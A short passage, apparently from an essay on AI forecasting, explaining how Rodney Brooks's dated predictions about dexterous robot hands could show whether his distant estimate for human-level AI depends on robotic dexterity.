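Brooks's own case is unusually easy to test because he publishes dated predictions and scores them every year. He expects dexterous robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030 and hopes to see them by 2040. If he still puts human-level AI three centuries away after they arrive, his estimate never depended on hands, but it probably did if he brings the date forward by a hundred years or so.
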